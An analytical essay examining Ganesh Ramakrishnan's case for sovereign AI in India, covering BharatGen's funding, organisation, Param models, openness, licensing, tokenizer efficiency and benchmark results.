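# Ganesh Ramakrishnan's case for sovereign AI and India-built foundation models

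## Who Ramakrishnan is and what BharatGen has built

Ganesh Ramakrishnan is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay and the founding director of BharatGen, a government-funded project that trains AI models for Indian languages. He argues that India needs sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, inspect, run and change under its own authority. People who use the term disagree about how much control it requires. Ramakrishnan thinks it requires India to train its own foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that other developers adapt to many tasks. He is trying to do this through BharatGen, so its budget, legal form and models are evidence for or against his case.

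### From IBM Research to BharatGPT

Ramakrishnan received his doctorate from IIT Bombay in 2004 and joined IBM Research India, where he worked on extracting information from large bodies of text. He returned to IIT Bombay as a faculty member in 2009. According to *Ganesh Ramakrishnan*, Analytics India Magazine's speaker profile for its Cypher conference, his research at the institute produced Udaan, a translation system for Indian languages, and DECILE, a framework for machine learning where data and computing power are scarce. He also heads the institute's Koita Centre for Digital Health and is a core member of Bhashini, a government initiative that collects data in Indian languages.

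Udaan handles scanned documents as well as plain text, and it led to Bharat Bhasha Tech, a company that IIT Bombay incubated. The project also seems to have shaped what came later. In Analytics India Magazine's *[Exclusive] How BharatGPT Will Mark India on the Global AI Map*, Ramakrishnan said Udaan had convinced him that releasing models was not enough and that people also had to be able to use them.

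The subject of that interview was BharatGPT, the plan that preceded BharatGen. Ramakrishnan traced it to a conversation during the ChatGPT boom, in which a former telecom secretary encouraged him to lead an Indian-language AI effort. He wanted to build foundation models from scratch, for speech and images as well as text, through a partnership between the state, universities and companies. The telecom firm Jio and a healthcare company, Seetha Mahalaxmi Healthcare, had joined. The interview carries no year. It does mention a presentation to the software industry body NASSCOM on 30 November, and since the ChatGPT boom came before that and BharatGen after it, the year must be 2023. (CoRover, a private company, also publishes models under the name BharatGPT. They are a separate product.)

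BharatGen kept most of the academic partners, but the private sector has a smaller role than planned. Funding is now entirely public, and the government names IBM, Zoho and NASSCOM as the project's industry partners.

### The organisation and its money

BharatGen began in September 2024, as Kanchwala reports in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. The Cypher profile instead gives October 2024, and Rishi Bal, BharatGen's chief executive, speaks of a launch in June 2025, when the first language model came out. The Department of Science and Technology's announcement, *Launch of BharatGen*, described a two-year project with milestones up to July 2026. It named seven institutions: the IITs at Bombay, Madras, Kanpur, Hyderabad and Mandi, the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad and the Indian Institute of Management in Indore.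 IIT Kharagpur and IIIT Delhi joined later, bringing the total to nine.

The consortium set up a non-profit company, the BharatGen Technology Foundation, under Section 8 of India's Companies Act. In Analytics India Magazine's *BharatGen's 'Recipe' for Building a Trillion Parameters Indic Model*, Bal said they chose this form because a for-profit company would always face questions and a non-profit can win academic and private partners more easily. The article also reports that the government takes a stake in return for its support, through board seats or convertible debentures, and that critics fear too much state control over the models. Bal answered that the state is "just another investor with expectations".

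Ramakrishnan and Bal hold different posts, though press reports tend to blur the distinction. When the largest award came in September 2025, Ramakrishnan was principal investigator, the academic head of the research, and Bal was executive vice president. By February 2026 Bal was chief executive. Both men give interviews about why India needs its own models, and their reasons overlap but are not identical, so it matters who is speaking. In November 2026 BharatGen added an advisory board of eight, including the head of the National Stock Exchange and two retired deputy chiefs of the armed forces. The board has no stated power to approve or block decisions.

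Two public bodies fund BharatGen. The Department of Science and Technology gave Rs 235 crore (a crore is ten million) as seed money. Its secretary, Abhay Karandikar, says in NDTV's *How BharatGen Is Building India's Sovereign AI Future* that the department approved the sum before the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, existed. The Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, according to the OECD. BharatGen's larger grant came from the mission. SMEStreet's *BharatGen Receives ₹988.6 Crore to Build India's AI Models* (2025) quotes the secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which funds the mission, on an award of Rs 988.6 crore over one year.

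The two sums add up to Rs 1,223.6 crore. Ramakrishnan gave a slightly higher total, "more than Rs 1,235 crore", in a February 2026 interview in The Federal, *India's focus shifting from AI adoption to production*. He may have rounded the ministry's award up to Rs 1,000 crore. The Department of Science and Technology's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen" as India's first sovereign multilingual and multimodal* and IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative* both put the ministry's share at Rs 1,058 crore, and IIT Bombay gives a total of Rs 1,293 crore. Neither page explains the extra Rs 69 crore or so, and in November 2026 Kanchwala still described the total as unsettled.

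Most of the ministry's award is computing time. Das (2025), in *BharatGen is highest-funded AI entity with $112-mn grant*, reports that the incentives in this funding round are mostly access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI models. BharatGen got the use of 13,642 Nvidia GPUs for 12 months. Officials put the net outlay on BharatGen at about $100 million, or Rs 860 crore. Even if all of that went on GPUs, it would be about $7,300 each, a fraction of what one costs to buy, so the ministry is in effect renting machines for BharatGen. BharatGen told Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, that less than a quarter of the award would cover staff, data and overheads. With the seed money added, BharatGen has less than about Rs 480 crore for people, data and running costs, well under half of the headline total. At the time of the February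 interview, Ramakrishnan counted close to 60 full-time engineers.

### How a foundation model is made

Ramakrishnan's arguments center on who controls each stage of building a model. Those stages are easiest to follow with Param-1, BharatGen's first language model, as the example.

To build a model, the builder first gathers text from books, websites, public records and other sources, then removes duplicates and junk and decides how much of each language and subject to keep. The data's provenance is the record of where it came from and how the builder processed it. Indian-language text made up over 25% of Param-1's training data, according to BharatGen's paper *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025).

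A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes, which are often shorter than a word. A tokenizer designed around English tends to split Hindi or Tamil words into many fragments, so the model needs more steps for the same sentence. BharatGen therefore adapted its tokenizer to Indian scripts.

Next comes pre-training, the expensive part. A language model is essentially a huge formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that formula. Param-1 has 2.9 billion of them, and they start out random. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a slightly higher probability. BharatGen repeated this over 7.5 trillion tokens on 512 GPUs, according to its *Param-1-Instruct*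 (2026). A model is built from scratch if its training starts from random values, on data the builder chose, rather than from another developer's finished model.

At this point the model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose, fixes that. BharatGen trained Param-1 on about 800,000 examples, going through them three times on 32 GPUs. The software also adjusted the model in much smaller steps, at most a sixtieth the size of the largest ones in pre-training. So fine-tuning takes little computing power, and it mostly changes how the model uses what it learned in pre-training.

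Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Its cost recurs with every use, and Ramakrishnan calls it "the real killer". He told NDTV that serving 1.4 billion people from central data centres would take an unsustainable amount of energy. Users also hand over their own data during inference, so a hospital or court that wants its data to stay on machines inside the country, known as data residency, has to know where inference happens. The strictest arrangement is an air-gapped system, which is cut off from outside networks. India's subsidies favour building models over running them. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the mission covers the whole computing bill for foundation-model work and 40% for inference and applications.

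Someone who uses a foreign company's chatbot controls almost none of these stages. Downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can obtain and run, gives the user control over fine-tuning and inference. But the user inherits the original developer's choice of data and often cannot find out what it was. Only the builder of a model decides everything from the data onwards, and even the builder does not control the equipment. BharatGen trained Param-1 on Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's software.

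### The models

BharatGen has released text, speech and document models since 2025. The main ones are these:

| Date | Model | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Param-1 | Text model for Hindi and English, 2.9 billion parameters |
| 2025 | Shrutam | Speech recognition, 30 million parameters |
| 2025 | Sooktam | Text-to-speech in nine Indian languages, 150 million parameters |
| 2025 | Patram | Model that reads images of documents, 7 billion parameters |
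| January 2026 | Param-1-7B-MoE | Text model for English, Hindi and 14 other Indian languages, 7 billion parameters |
| 16 February 2026 | Param2 | Text model for 22 Indian languages and English, 17 billion parameters |
| By spring 2026 | Shrutam-2, Sooktam-2 | New speech models, each for 12 languages |
| May 2026 | Param-1-5B | Text model for Hindi and English with more mathematics and code, 5 billion parameters |

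BharatGen released the 7-billion-parameter model, though some accounts mention it only as an intermediate step. It was trained on 4 trillion tokens, according to BharatGen's *Param-1-7B-MoE Advancing Multilingual GenAI for India* (2026), the model's page on the government's AI repository, AIKosh. NDTV reports that the model covers 16 Indian languages, which matches the page only if English is counted.

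BharatGen launched Param2 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Padmanabhan (2026), in *'Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI'*, dates the launch to 16 February. A version that reasons step by step followed on AIKosh in March. Like the 7-billion-parameter model, Param2 is a "mixture of experts", meaning its parameters sit in 64 specialised blocks, only some of which process any one token. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) lists 2.4 billion active parameters out of 17 billion, so a request takes about as much computing as it would on a far smaller model. The training data came to about 22 trillion tokens, roughly three times Param-1's. This seems inconsistent with the Cypher profile, which describes BharatGen's approach as building on small, carefully curated datasets.

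The models that came after February 2026 were mostly smaller. BharatGen's *Param-1-5B* (2026) lists access to that model as restricted. In November, Param2 was still the largest model on Kanchwala's list, well short of BharatGen's target of a trillion parameters.

BharatGen describes its models as built from scratch. Its technical pages support this for the Param text models, but the claim needs more support for some of the others. AIKosh describes Shrutam-2 as a speech encoder joined to an already trained language model, without saying whose. The Department of Science and Technology says Patram was trained on 2.5 billion tokens, one three-thousandth of Param-1's total, though Patram has more than twice as many parameters. One would expect that amount for adapting an existing model, but it doesn't prove that BharatGen did so, since the figure may cover only the last stage of training.

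BharatGen has also fine-tuned Param-1 for farming and finance, and released models for law and for Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine. It built demonstrations on top of its models, such as Krishi Sathi, which answers farmers' spoken questions over WhatsApp, and DocBodh, which explains documents to citizens. IIT Bombay calls these both "real applications" and proofs of concept on the same page. Bal told Anzar and Shivam (2026), in *'This Isn't Day One Of AI; It Is Hour One'*, that BharatGen's work with users was at the pilot stage in February 2026, which fits the second description better.

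### The four arguments and where he makes them

Ramakrishnan gives four main reasons for building such models in India:

- A country does not really control a model unless it can see where the data came from, how training went and what failed, which is why he wants models to be a "glass box".
- Indian languages share sounds, vocabulary and grammar, and models designed around English do not serve them or the cultures behind them well.
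- Indians must produce AI as well as consume it, so that the country keeps access to models of its own whatever foreign companies do.
- BharatGen should release its models and the recipes for making them as a public good, so that startups and public institutions can build on them.

When BharatGen launched, the science minister, Jitendra Singh, compared it to UPI, India's payments network. UPI is the best-known part of the country's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which public bodies and companies build services.

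Ramakrishnan has made his case mainly in press interviews, conference talks and co-authored papers, so a reader has to piece it together. Many of the interviews came out around a launch or a funding award, and the interviewers seldom challenge him. Some articles also make it hard to tell his words from other people's. The NDTV reporter's own statement that India "cannot depend indefinitely on foreign AI systems" sounds like Ramakrishnan, and Agarwal attributes one statement to him "alongside" Bal.

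Several of the talks and interviews are available as machine transcripts. The Federal discloses that an AI model transcribed its interview and that editors then checked the text. The published version still quotes Ramakrishnan describing Param2 as a "17-million parameter" model, then gives the correct figure, 17 billion, a few answers later. Because an error that large survived editing, the exact wording of these transcripts deserves less trust than their general sense.

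## Control of data and models, and their release as a public good

Ramakrishnan's argument about control has three premises:

1. Whoever does not know what data went into a model, how its developer trained it and why it fails does not control it.
2. Indian courts, hospitals, ministries and armed forces need that control.
3. Only models built from scratch in India give it to them.

Ramakrishnan makes these points in separate interviews, some more firmly than others. He is clearest on the first, telling NDTV in February 2026 that people who lack this knowledge of a model "don't really control it". He wants glass-box models partly so that institutions can learn from a model's failures and help design the next one. He described control to The Federal as a matter of degree: "The more transparency there is, the more sovereignty there is."

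In an interview with the news agency ANI, which LatestLY carried in September 2025, Ramakrishnan named defence and research laboratories as places that need air-gapped systems. He said they must control everything between the input data and the output. The longer list of users, which includes courts, banks and hospitals, comes from NDTV's reporter rather than Ramakrishnan, though he works with hospitals and state governments.

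In support of the third premise, Ramakrishnan told ANI that sovereignty means understanding "the entire recipes", which he likened to owning the seeds of a tree instead of relying on foreign sources. Someone who has only the tree can use it but cannot easily grow another. He told Analytics India Magazine that the recipes include knowing when to train a small model from scratch and when to "distill" one, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. In July 2026 he told IIT Madras's magazine *Shaastra* that India "can and must control" a model's data, its architecture, its training and the values that developers build in during post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes fine-tuning (*AI for India*, 2026).

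The case for spending public money on pre-training depends on something close to the claim that only an Indian model built from scratch will do. None of this quite amounts to that claim, and distillation can even start from someone else's model, so the claim is worth testing.

### Three meanings of control

Control can mean that data stays in the country (data residency), that the user can run and change a model without anyone's permission (operational control), or that the user knows how the model was made. An institution can have one without the others:

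| Arrangement | Does data stay in India? | Can India run and change the model freely? | Does India know how it was made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model reached over the internet, with data stored in India | Partly | No | No |
| Foreign open-weight model on an air-gapped Indian server | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer published |
| Indian-built model on imported chips | Yes, if it runs in India | Yes, on chips already there | The builder does; others depend on what it discloses |

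Storing data in India achieves little by itself if a foreign company runs the model, because users' questions still pass through the company's systems and the company can alter or withdraw the model. Storing data in India doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In November 2026, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, described underground markets that sell prompts and responses taken from inference providers, reportedly for about $1,000 per terabyte. Some of this material can reveal the internet addresses of core banking systems and access tokens, which work like passwords. They criticize weak security at outside providers in general, and an Indian provider could leak data too.

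An Indian model that uses imported chips passes Ramakrishnan's test, because his July list does not include chips. A foreign chip seller could still make the next model harder to train, but it could not take away India's knowledge of how to train it.

### The open-weight objection

The hardest case for Ramakrishnan is a foreign open-weight model on an air-gapped server. A court can use one to keep its files secret, without the risk that a company will switch the system off. It can also fine-tune the model on Indian law at little cost. Indian institutions consider foreign open-weight models good enough for some work. In 2025 Maharashtra's government announced a pilot of Meta's Llama to make official documents easier to use, as Lokmat Times reported. Sarvam AI, a private Indian company that builds its own models with government-subsidised computing, now also plans to serve foreign open-weight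 models, including Chinese ones.

Bal has answered this objection more directly than Ramakrishnan has. In his interview with Anzar and Shivam, he asked whether users of an outside model, "even an open-weights one", truly control its supply, know what went into it and can fix it when something goes wrong.

The point about knowledge is a good one, since many developers keep their training data secret. A court can test their models for bias, but tests mostly find the faults someone thought to look for. Still, this is an argument for disclosure, and a developer's nationality doesn't determine whether it discloses its data. Indian ownership does add leverage. The government funds BharatGen and has a representative in the company, so it can demand records that Meta could refuse to hand over.

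Full records of a model's training data show what it learned from, but its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and developers cannot yet reliably work out from these why it gave a particular answer. If control requires knowing why a model behaves as it does, then nobody, including its builder, fully controls a large model.

BharatGen's own work gives some support to the point about repair. Param-1 sometimes failed to recall facts after its first phase of training, according to *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*. BharatGen then trained it on 2 trillion tokens of mostly new, fact-rich text, drawing 20% from the original data to keep the model's language skills stable. A user of an open-weight model could continue its training in the same way, but would have to guess at a substitute for the original data.

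Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who is building his own scientific model, told Shaastra that companies release model weights because it helps their businesses, and that they may eventually stop. If they did, a model already on an Indian server would keep working but would fall behind newer ones, and a country that had never trained a model would need years to catch up.

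I think these replies justify having people in India who can build models, and an Indian model for uses where the origin of the data matters. They do not show that every court or hospital needs an Indian model. For a hospital mainly worried about leaked records, a foreign open-weight model on its own server is enough.

### How open BharatGen's models are

By Ramakrishnan's standard, BharatGen should disclose its models' data, training and failures. It has released the weights of most of its text models on AIKosh and on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. It has also disclosed a good deal about how Param-1 was trained.

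The Param-1 paper names the main sources of its training data. In the first phase of training, the English text came largely from public collections such as FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, and the Hindi text from scanned books, translations made with Udaan and a collection called Sangraha. The paper also describes the hardware, the training phases and the filters that removed duplicates and personal details. The training data itself does not appear to be among the seven datasets listed on BharatGen's Hugging Face page in June 2026, which all appear to be tests for models.

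Some of the paper's disclosures complicate the claim of Indian control. It describes a tokenizer that BharatGen designed for Indian scripts, but says Param-1 used Nvidia's Nemotron tokenizer instead. BharatGen also used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to write fine-tuning examples. It used Qwen, another Chinese model, to grade examples for relevance, fluency, helpfulness and fit, and kept only those with full marks. BharatGen did make some choices about values, since it wrote the grading rules and filtered out casteist and other offensive material. But Chinese models wrote and judged part of the fine-tuning text, and Ramakrishnan lists post-training values among the things India must control.

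BharatGen discloses less about Param2. The model's Hugging Face page, *Param-2-17B*, gives token counts for broad types of data, such as English, code and mathematics, but names no sources beyond saying that some text came from the internet. It also gives the architecture, the training time of 24 days and an estimate of the energy used. The page lists 576 "GPU hours", which is only the number of hours in 24 days. The energy estimate of about 258,000 kilowatt-hours implies 512 GPUs drawing 700 watts each, with a quarter added for overheads. Running that many GPUs for 24 days comes to nearly 295,000 GPU-hours. Outsiders can spot the mistake because BharatGen published its working, which is a small point in favour of the glass box.

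The page includes a frank warning that Param2 has had no safety training, can produce false or harmful text and is not ready for use in real services. It also reports tests on which foreign open-weight models scored better. These disclosures are useful, but they fall far short of a record of failed training runs and abandoned ideas, which an institution would need in order to learn from BharatGen's failures.

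Ramakrishnan talks about provenance mostly in connection with speech. He told The Federal that BharatGen began with five companies supplying recordings and now collects them by postal code. It checks where each recording came from and whether it already has a copy. Knowing the source lets BharatGen trace a fault or a missing dialect back to a supplier or district. Checking for duplicates matters because they make a collection look larger and more varied than it is, and a model trained on them gives the repeated voices too much weight. Outsiders cannot verify the results of these checks unless BharatGen publishes the records.

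### Release as a public good

Ramakrishnan wants startups and public institutions to run BharatGen's models themselves, rather than have BharatGen run a national chatbot. The Department of Science and Technology promised much the same when it launched the project in 2024, including an open-source platform and "detailed technical recipes".

BharatGen's licences for its Param models exclude commercial use. Param2's Hugging Face page lists BharatGen's own non-commercial licence, while BharatGen's entry on AIKosh lists a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. BharatGen's *Param 1* also has a non-commercial licence. Bal has called the first Param model open source, but the usual definition of that term requires permission for commercial use. Sarvam has released a model on freer terms. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025) lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies build products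 on it.

A government school could probably use Param2 under these terms, but a startup selling a service would need a separate agreement. That fits badly with Ramakrishnan's statement to ANI that the public would get BharatGen's models through companies and startups. IIT Bombay says BharatGen planned to start charging companies for production use in 2026 so that it would depend less on grants. This may be a reasonable way to fund the work, but the businesses meant to spread the models would be paying for something built with public money.

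Officials and journalists compare BharatGen to UPI. NDTV's reporter presents UPI as a decentralised system that grew nationally without weakening local control. Ramakrishnan's remark about UPI to The Federal instead concerned people's willingness to adopt new technology. He agreed with the prime minister that Indians are not scared of AI, and said UPI succeeded because they were not scared of that either.

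The analogy between UPI and a language model is weak as a comparison of systems. UPI connects banks through a shared central network, and each new user makes it more useful to the others by giving them one more person to pay. A hospital gains little when a court downloads the same language model, unless the two share improvements.

### Does running models locally save energy?

Ramakrishnan also calls local inference "far more efficient" than inference in central data centres. He gave NDTV no measurements, and there are good reasons to expect central data centres to be more efficient for a model of the same size.

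A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory to produce each token. A busy data centre handles many requests together, so one fetch can serve several users. A server in a courthouse may handle one request at a time and sit idle in between, still drawing power. The energy used per answer therefore depends heavily on how busy the machine is. To illustrate with invented figures, a courthouse server that draws 500 watts and answers 10 questions an hour uses 50 watt-hours per answer, while a data-centre machine that draws 5,000 watts and answers 10,000 questions an hour uses half a watt-hour.

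Data centres spend extra energy on cooling and other overheads. BharatGen's estimate for training Param2 adds 25% for this. At that rate, removing the overhead would save only a fifth of the total, and poor use of local machines could easily cancel out that saving. Param2 also needs at least 34 gigabytes of graphics memory, so most offices would have to buy new hardware.

Ramakrishnan favours small models for particular fields partly because they are cheap to run. Running one on a phone or computer that is already on could save energy, but most of the saving comes from the model's size, and a data centre could run the same model. Confidentiality is a better reason for a court to keep a model on its own premises, even if doing so uses more electricity.

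### Professionals and risks

Ramakrishnan told NDTV that AI should make teachers, judges and doctors more effective, not replace them. Releasing models for local use cannot guarantee this, because an institution with its own copy decides how to use it and how many people to employ. BharatGen also tells organisations that deploy Param2 to handle safety themselves by testing the model, filtering its output and monitoring it. A district court may be unable to do this work, even if a large hospital can.

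The risks he names in the same interview are hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), energy use, governance and ethics. He says India can learn from other countries' mistakes in these areas, but doesn't say which mistakes of governance or ethics he means. He adds that AI must not weaken India's culture, institutions or sovereignty. Elsewhere he discusses the exposure of private data and, for hospitals, patients' consent.

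### MahaGPT and MedSum

MahaGPT is an assistant that helps people navigate Maharashtra's administrative orders in Marathi and English. BharatGen developed it with MITRA, a state government body, and planned to demonstrate it at the February 2026 summit, according to Voice&Data. Lobo (2026) reported in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay, BharatGen Technology Foundation Ink Pact To Boost AI* that the state, IIT Bombay and BharatGen also signed an agreement that month, which included pilot projects. Neither account gives a number of users or an accuracy rate.

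Ramakrishnan told Shaastra that nobody can get accurate answers in Marathi about a Maharashtra water order just by querying a foreign company's model. He may be right that the model alone is not enough. But tools that answer such questions usually search the documents first and pass the relevant ones to a model, so good digital records may matter as much as who trained the model. The Llama pilot had a similar purpose.

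Maharashtra has not committed to BharatGen alone either. It approved Sarvam's Indus system for about 2,500 officials, at a cost of Rs 11.26 crore over two years, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments*. Sarvam AI describes sovereignty there as keeping government data in India on systems that the state can inspect, a weaker requirement than Ramakrishnan's. The state also runs MAHA-AI, a platform for drafting, translation and search, on its own servers, according to NIC Maharashtra's *Hon'ble Chief Minister of Maharashtra, launches MAHA-AI* (2026). These products do somewhat different jobs, so the purchases don't prove that MahaGPT failed.

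MedSum seems to be further along. It turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into text, then into a clinical summary and an explanation in the patient's language. Amrita's School of AI developed it on BharatGen's models, and in February Ramakrishnan said the partners were still connecting it to Amrita's electronic records. CIO&Leader's *BharatGen and Amrita Institutions United AI for Healthcare* reports that "hundreds of doctors and patients" already use it, after clinical validation at hospitals in Faridabad and Kochi, but gives no error rate or measure of time saved. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, the university behind the hospitals, quotes a dermatologist who helped develop the tool and says it gives doctors back their time.

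A small American pilot shows why such impressions need checking. Stanford University (2026) tested a different tool, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, and reported that errors were rare and doctors' burnout fell. The doctors felt they saved more than 10 minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of about three minutes at best, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. Amrita could show whether MedSum does better or worse by publishing the same kind of logs, along with the errors its doctors correct.

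### Downloads

In February 2026 Bal said BharatGen's models had passed a thousand downloads. Later counts are higher, but very uneven:

| Date | Model | Site | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Param2 | Hugging Face | 2,283 in the previous month |
| April 2026 | Param-1-Instruct | Hugging Face | 1,608 in the previous month |
| June 2026 | Param2 | Hugging Face | 37,600, period not stated |
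| June 2026 | LegalParam | Hugging Face | 17, period not stated |
| Late October 2026 | Param-1 | AIKosh | 748 |
| Late October 2026 | Param2 | AIKosh | 94 |

The jump in Param2 downloads suggests growing interest, but one team or an automated program can download a model many times. Few people seem to be downloading Param2 from the government's own site. The figure for LegalParam, BharatGen's model for Indian law, is striking because courts are supposed to be among the institutions that most need Indian models. Downloads can also understate use, since a court could download LegalParam once and run it offline for years. BharatGen would know only if the court reported it.

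## Indian languages and culture in the models

Ramakrishnan makes separate claims about language and culture. He argues that global models serve Indian languages poorly and that a model trained on many of these languages at once can do better. He also argues that models trained mostly on Western text reproduce Western assumptions, so India needs models that reflect its own traditions. Test scores can largely settle the claim about language, but the cultural claim is harder to check because a model can write perfect Hindi and still express American opinions.

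### How one language can help another

Ramakrishnan asked NDTV why anyone should force Indian languages "into a Western linguistic mould" when these languages share sounds, words and grammar. He explained the idea more fully in The Federal's *IIT professor highlights BharatGen's challenges in building LLMs for 16 Indian languages*, using the sentence "I eat mangoes". The verb comes before the object in English, but at the end in Hindi (*main aam khata hoon*), Marathi (*mi aam khato*) and Tamil (*naan mambazham sapadren*).

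In joint training, a model uses the same parameters for every language. An adjustment that improves its prediction of how a Hindi sentence ends also changes how it handles Marathi, and if the two languages work in similar ways, the change probably helps both. Training on a language with a lot of text can therefore improve the model's performance in a similar language with little text.

Ramakrishnan also points to a grammar that the Sanskrit scholar Panini set out about 2,500 years ago. Its *karaka* framework labels each noun by its part in the action, such as the doer, the thing acted on or the instrument. Word endings usually mark these roles. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *raja*, "king", which becomes *rajanannu* when the king is the object of the action. Because the ending shows the role,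 speakers can reorder the words without changing who did what. Ramakrishnan's colleagues analysed six languages this way in a book called *Samanvaya*, and he says the languages looked very similar.

The six were Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Sanskrit, Kannada and Malayalam, all from India's two largest language families. Param2 also covers Santali and Bodo, which belong to two other families, and Kashmiri, which usually puts the verb second. Ramakrishnan was therefore wrong to tell The Federal that all Indian languages put the verb last, though he correctly told NDTV that "most" do.

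Indian languages use many different scripts, which makes their shared vocabulary less useful to text models. Related Tamil and Malayalam words can sound alike but have no written characters in common, so a text model may not detect the resemblance unless the developer converts both to one script. Speech models don't have this problem. Ramakrishnan says that shared structure only partly makes up for missing data.

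A foreign developer such as Google gets the same benefit if it trains on Hindi and Marathi together, so BharatGen needs better data or a better design to outperform Google's models.

### Tokens per word

The tokenizer is one place where design matters a great deal. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* compares how many tokens different tokenizers need for an average word:

| Language | BharatGen | Llama | Qwen | Nvidia Nemotron-Mini | Sarvam-M |
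|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Hindi | 1.43 | 2.65 | 4.66 | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| Tamil | 2.18 | 11.89 | 9.75 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| Odia | 1.75 | 15.91 | 12.92 | 17.24 | 17.23 |

A 1,000-word Tamil document comes to about 2,180 tokens with BharatGen's tokenizer and 11,890 with Llama's. A service that charges by the token would charge over five times as much for the document with Llama's tokenizer, and the model would take longer to write it. Long documents may also exceed the number of tokens a model can handle at a time. Param-1's limit is 2,048 tokens, which is about 1,170 words of Odia with BharatGen's tokenizer but only 119 with Nemotron-Mini's.

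Splitting a word into more fragments also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A hypothetical model that picks each token correctly 99% of the time would get a two-token word right 98% of the time and a twelve-token word right 89% of the time. Real models do better than this on long words because the last fragments are often easy to predict.

Sarvam-M offers some support for building models from scratch. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model usually inherits its tokenizer. Sarvam made Sarvam-M by further training a model from the French company Mistral, and its tokenizer performs exactly like the Mistral-based one in the paper's table, using more than 17 tokens for each Odia word. But foreign tokenizers vary widely, and Nvidia's uses less than a third as many tokens for Tamil as Llama's. Param-1 itself used a Nemotron tokenizer, with little loss of efficiency in Hindi.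 Param2's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the same number as BharatGen's own tokenizer, so Param2 may use that one.

### Param-1's results

Param-1 was trained only on Hindi and English, so it could not test the idea that Indian languages help one another. BharatGen describes the model's training data as 25% "Indic", but the only Indic language in it was Hindi, which made up about 37%. Hindi accounted for 1.52 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens in the first phase and half of the 2.5 trillion that followed.

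BharatGen compared Param-1 with open-weight models of similar size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MILU draws on Indian national and state exams, and Sanskriti asks in English about Indian festivals, food and customs. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Param-1 | Qwen2.5-3B | Sarvam-1 | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU in Hindi | 36.1 | 40.4 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
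| MILU in Hindi | 30.2 | 33.6 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Sanskriti | 60.2 | 69.7 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 55.5 |

Param-1 ranks in the middle of the models compared, and its MILU score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The paper's text reports better results than its tables, including 48.3% on MILU in Hindi and a win over Sarvam-1 on Hindi MMLU. The paper also gives a score of 73.4% on the Hindi version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. That figure is identical to the English score and is probably a copying mistake. BharatGen gives 43.1% on the model's own page.

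Param-1's best result was in writing Hindi, where it averaged 3.88 for grammar, meaning and relevance, against 3.06 for Sarvam-1 and 2.37 for Gemma. The scores came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model and an odd choice for evaluating Hindi.

### Param2's results

Param2 is a better test of joint training, since it covers 22 Indian languages. According to BharatGen's *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*, about 11 trillion of its 22 trillion training tokens were English and 3.5 trillion were in Indian languages. That is 16%, well below Param-1's share, and less than the 4.3 trillion tokens of computer code. The same page compares Param2 with several open-weight models, including one from OpenAI (gpt-oss-20b) and one from DeepSeek:

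| Test | Param2 | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU in English | 57.8 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| MMLU in Hindi | 59.2 | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) in English | 56.8 | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| ARC Challenge in ten Indian languages | 36.4 | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| Sanskriti | 66.5 | 75.1 | 74.6 |

The MMLU scores are the best evidence for Ramakrishnan's linguistic claim. Both foreign models do much worse in Hindi than in English, while Param2 does about equally well in both. On the science test, however, Param2 scores 20 points lower in ten Indian languages than in English, so whatever it gained in Hindi has not fully carried over to the others. BharatGen reports no comparison with otherwise identical models each trained on a single Indian language, which would show how much the joint training helped.

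BharatGen also switched off step-by-step reasoning for every model. That handicaps gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI designed to reason before answering.

### Indian tests and the leading foreign models

Two larger tests come from one team, whose members list both the Indian Institute of Management in Indore and BharatGen as affiliations. *ParamBench* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 openly available models on 17,275 exam questions in Hindi, covering 21 subjects from law to yoga. Google's Gemma3-27B scored highest, at 56.4%, but got only about a third of the questions on Carnatic music right. Param-1 was among the small models, where another Google model led with 40.2%.

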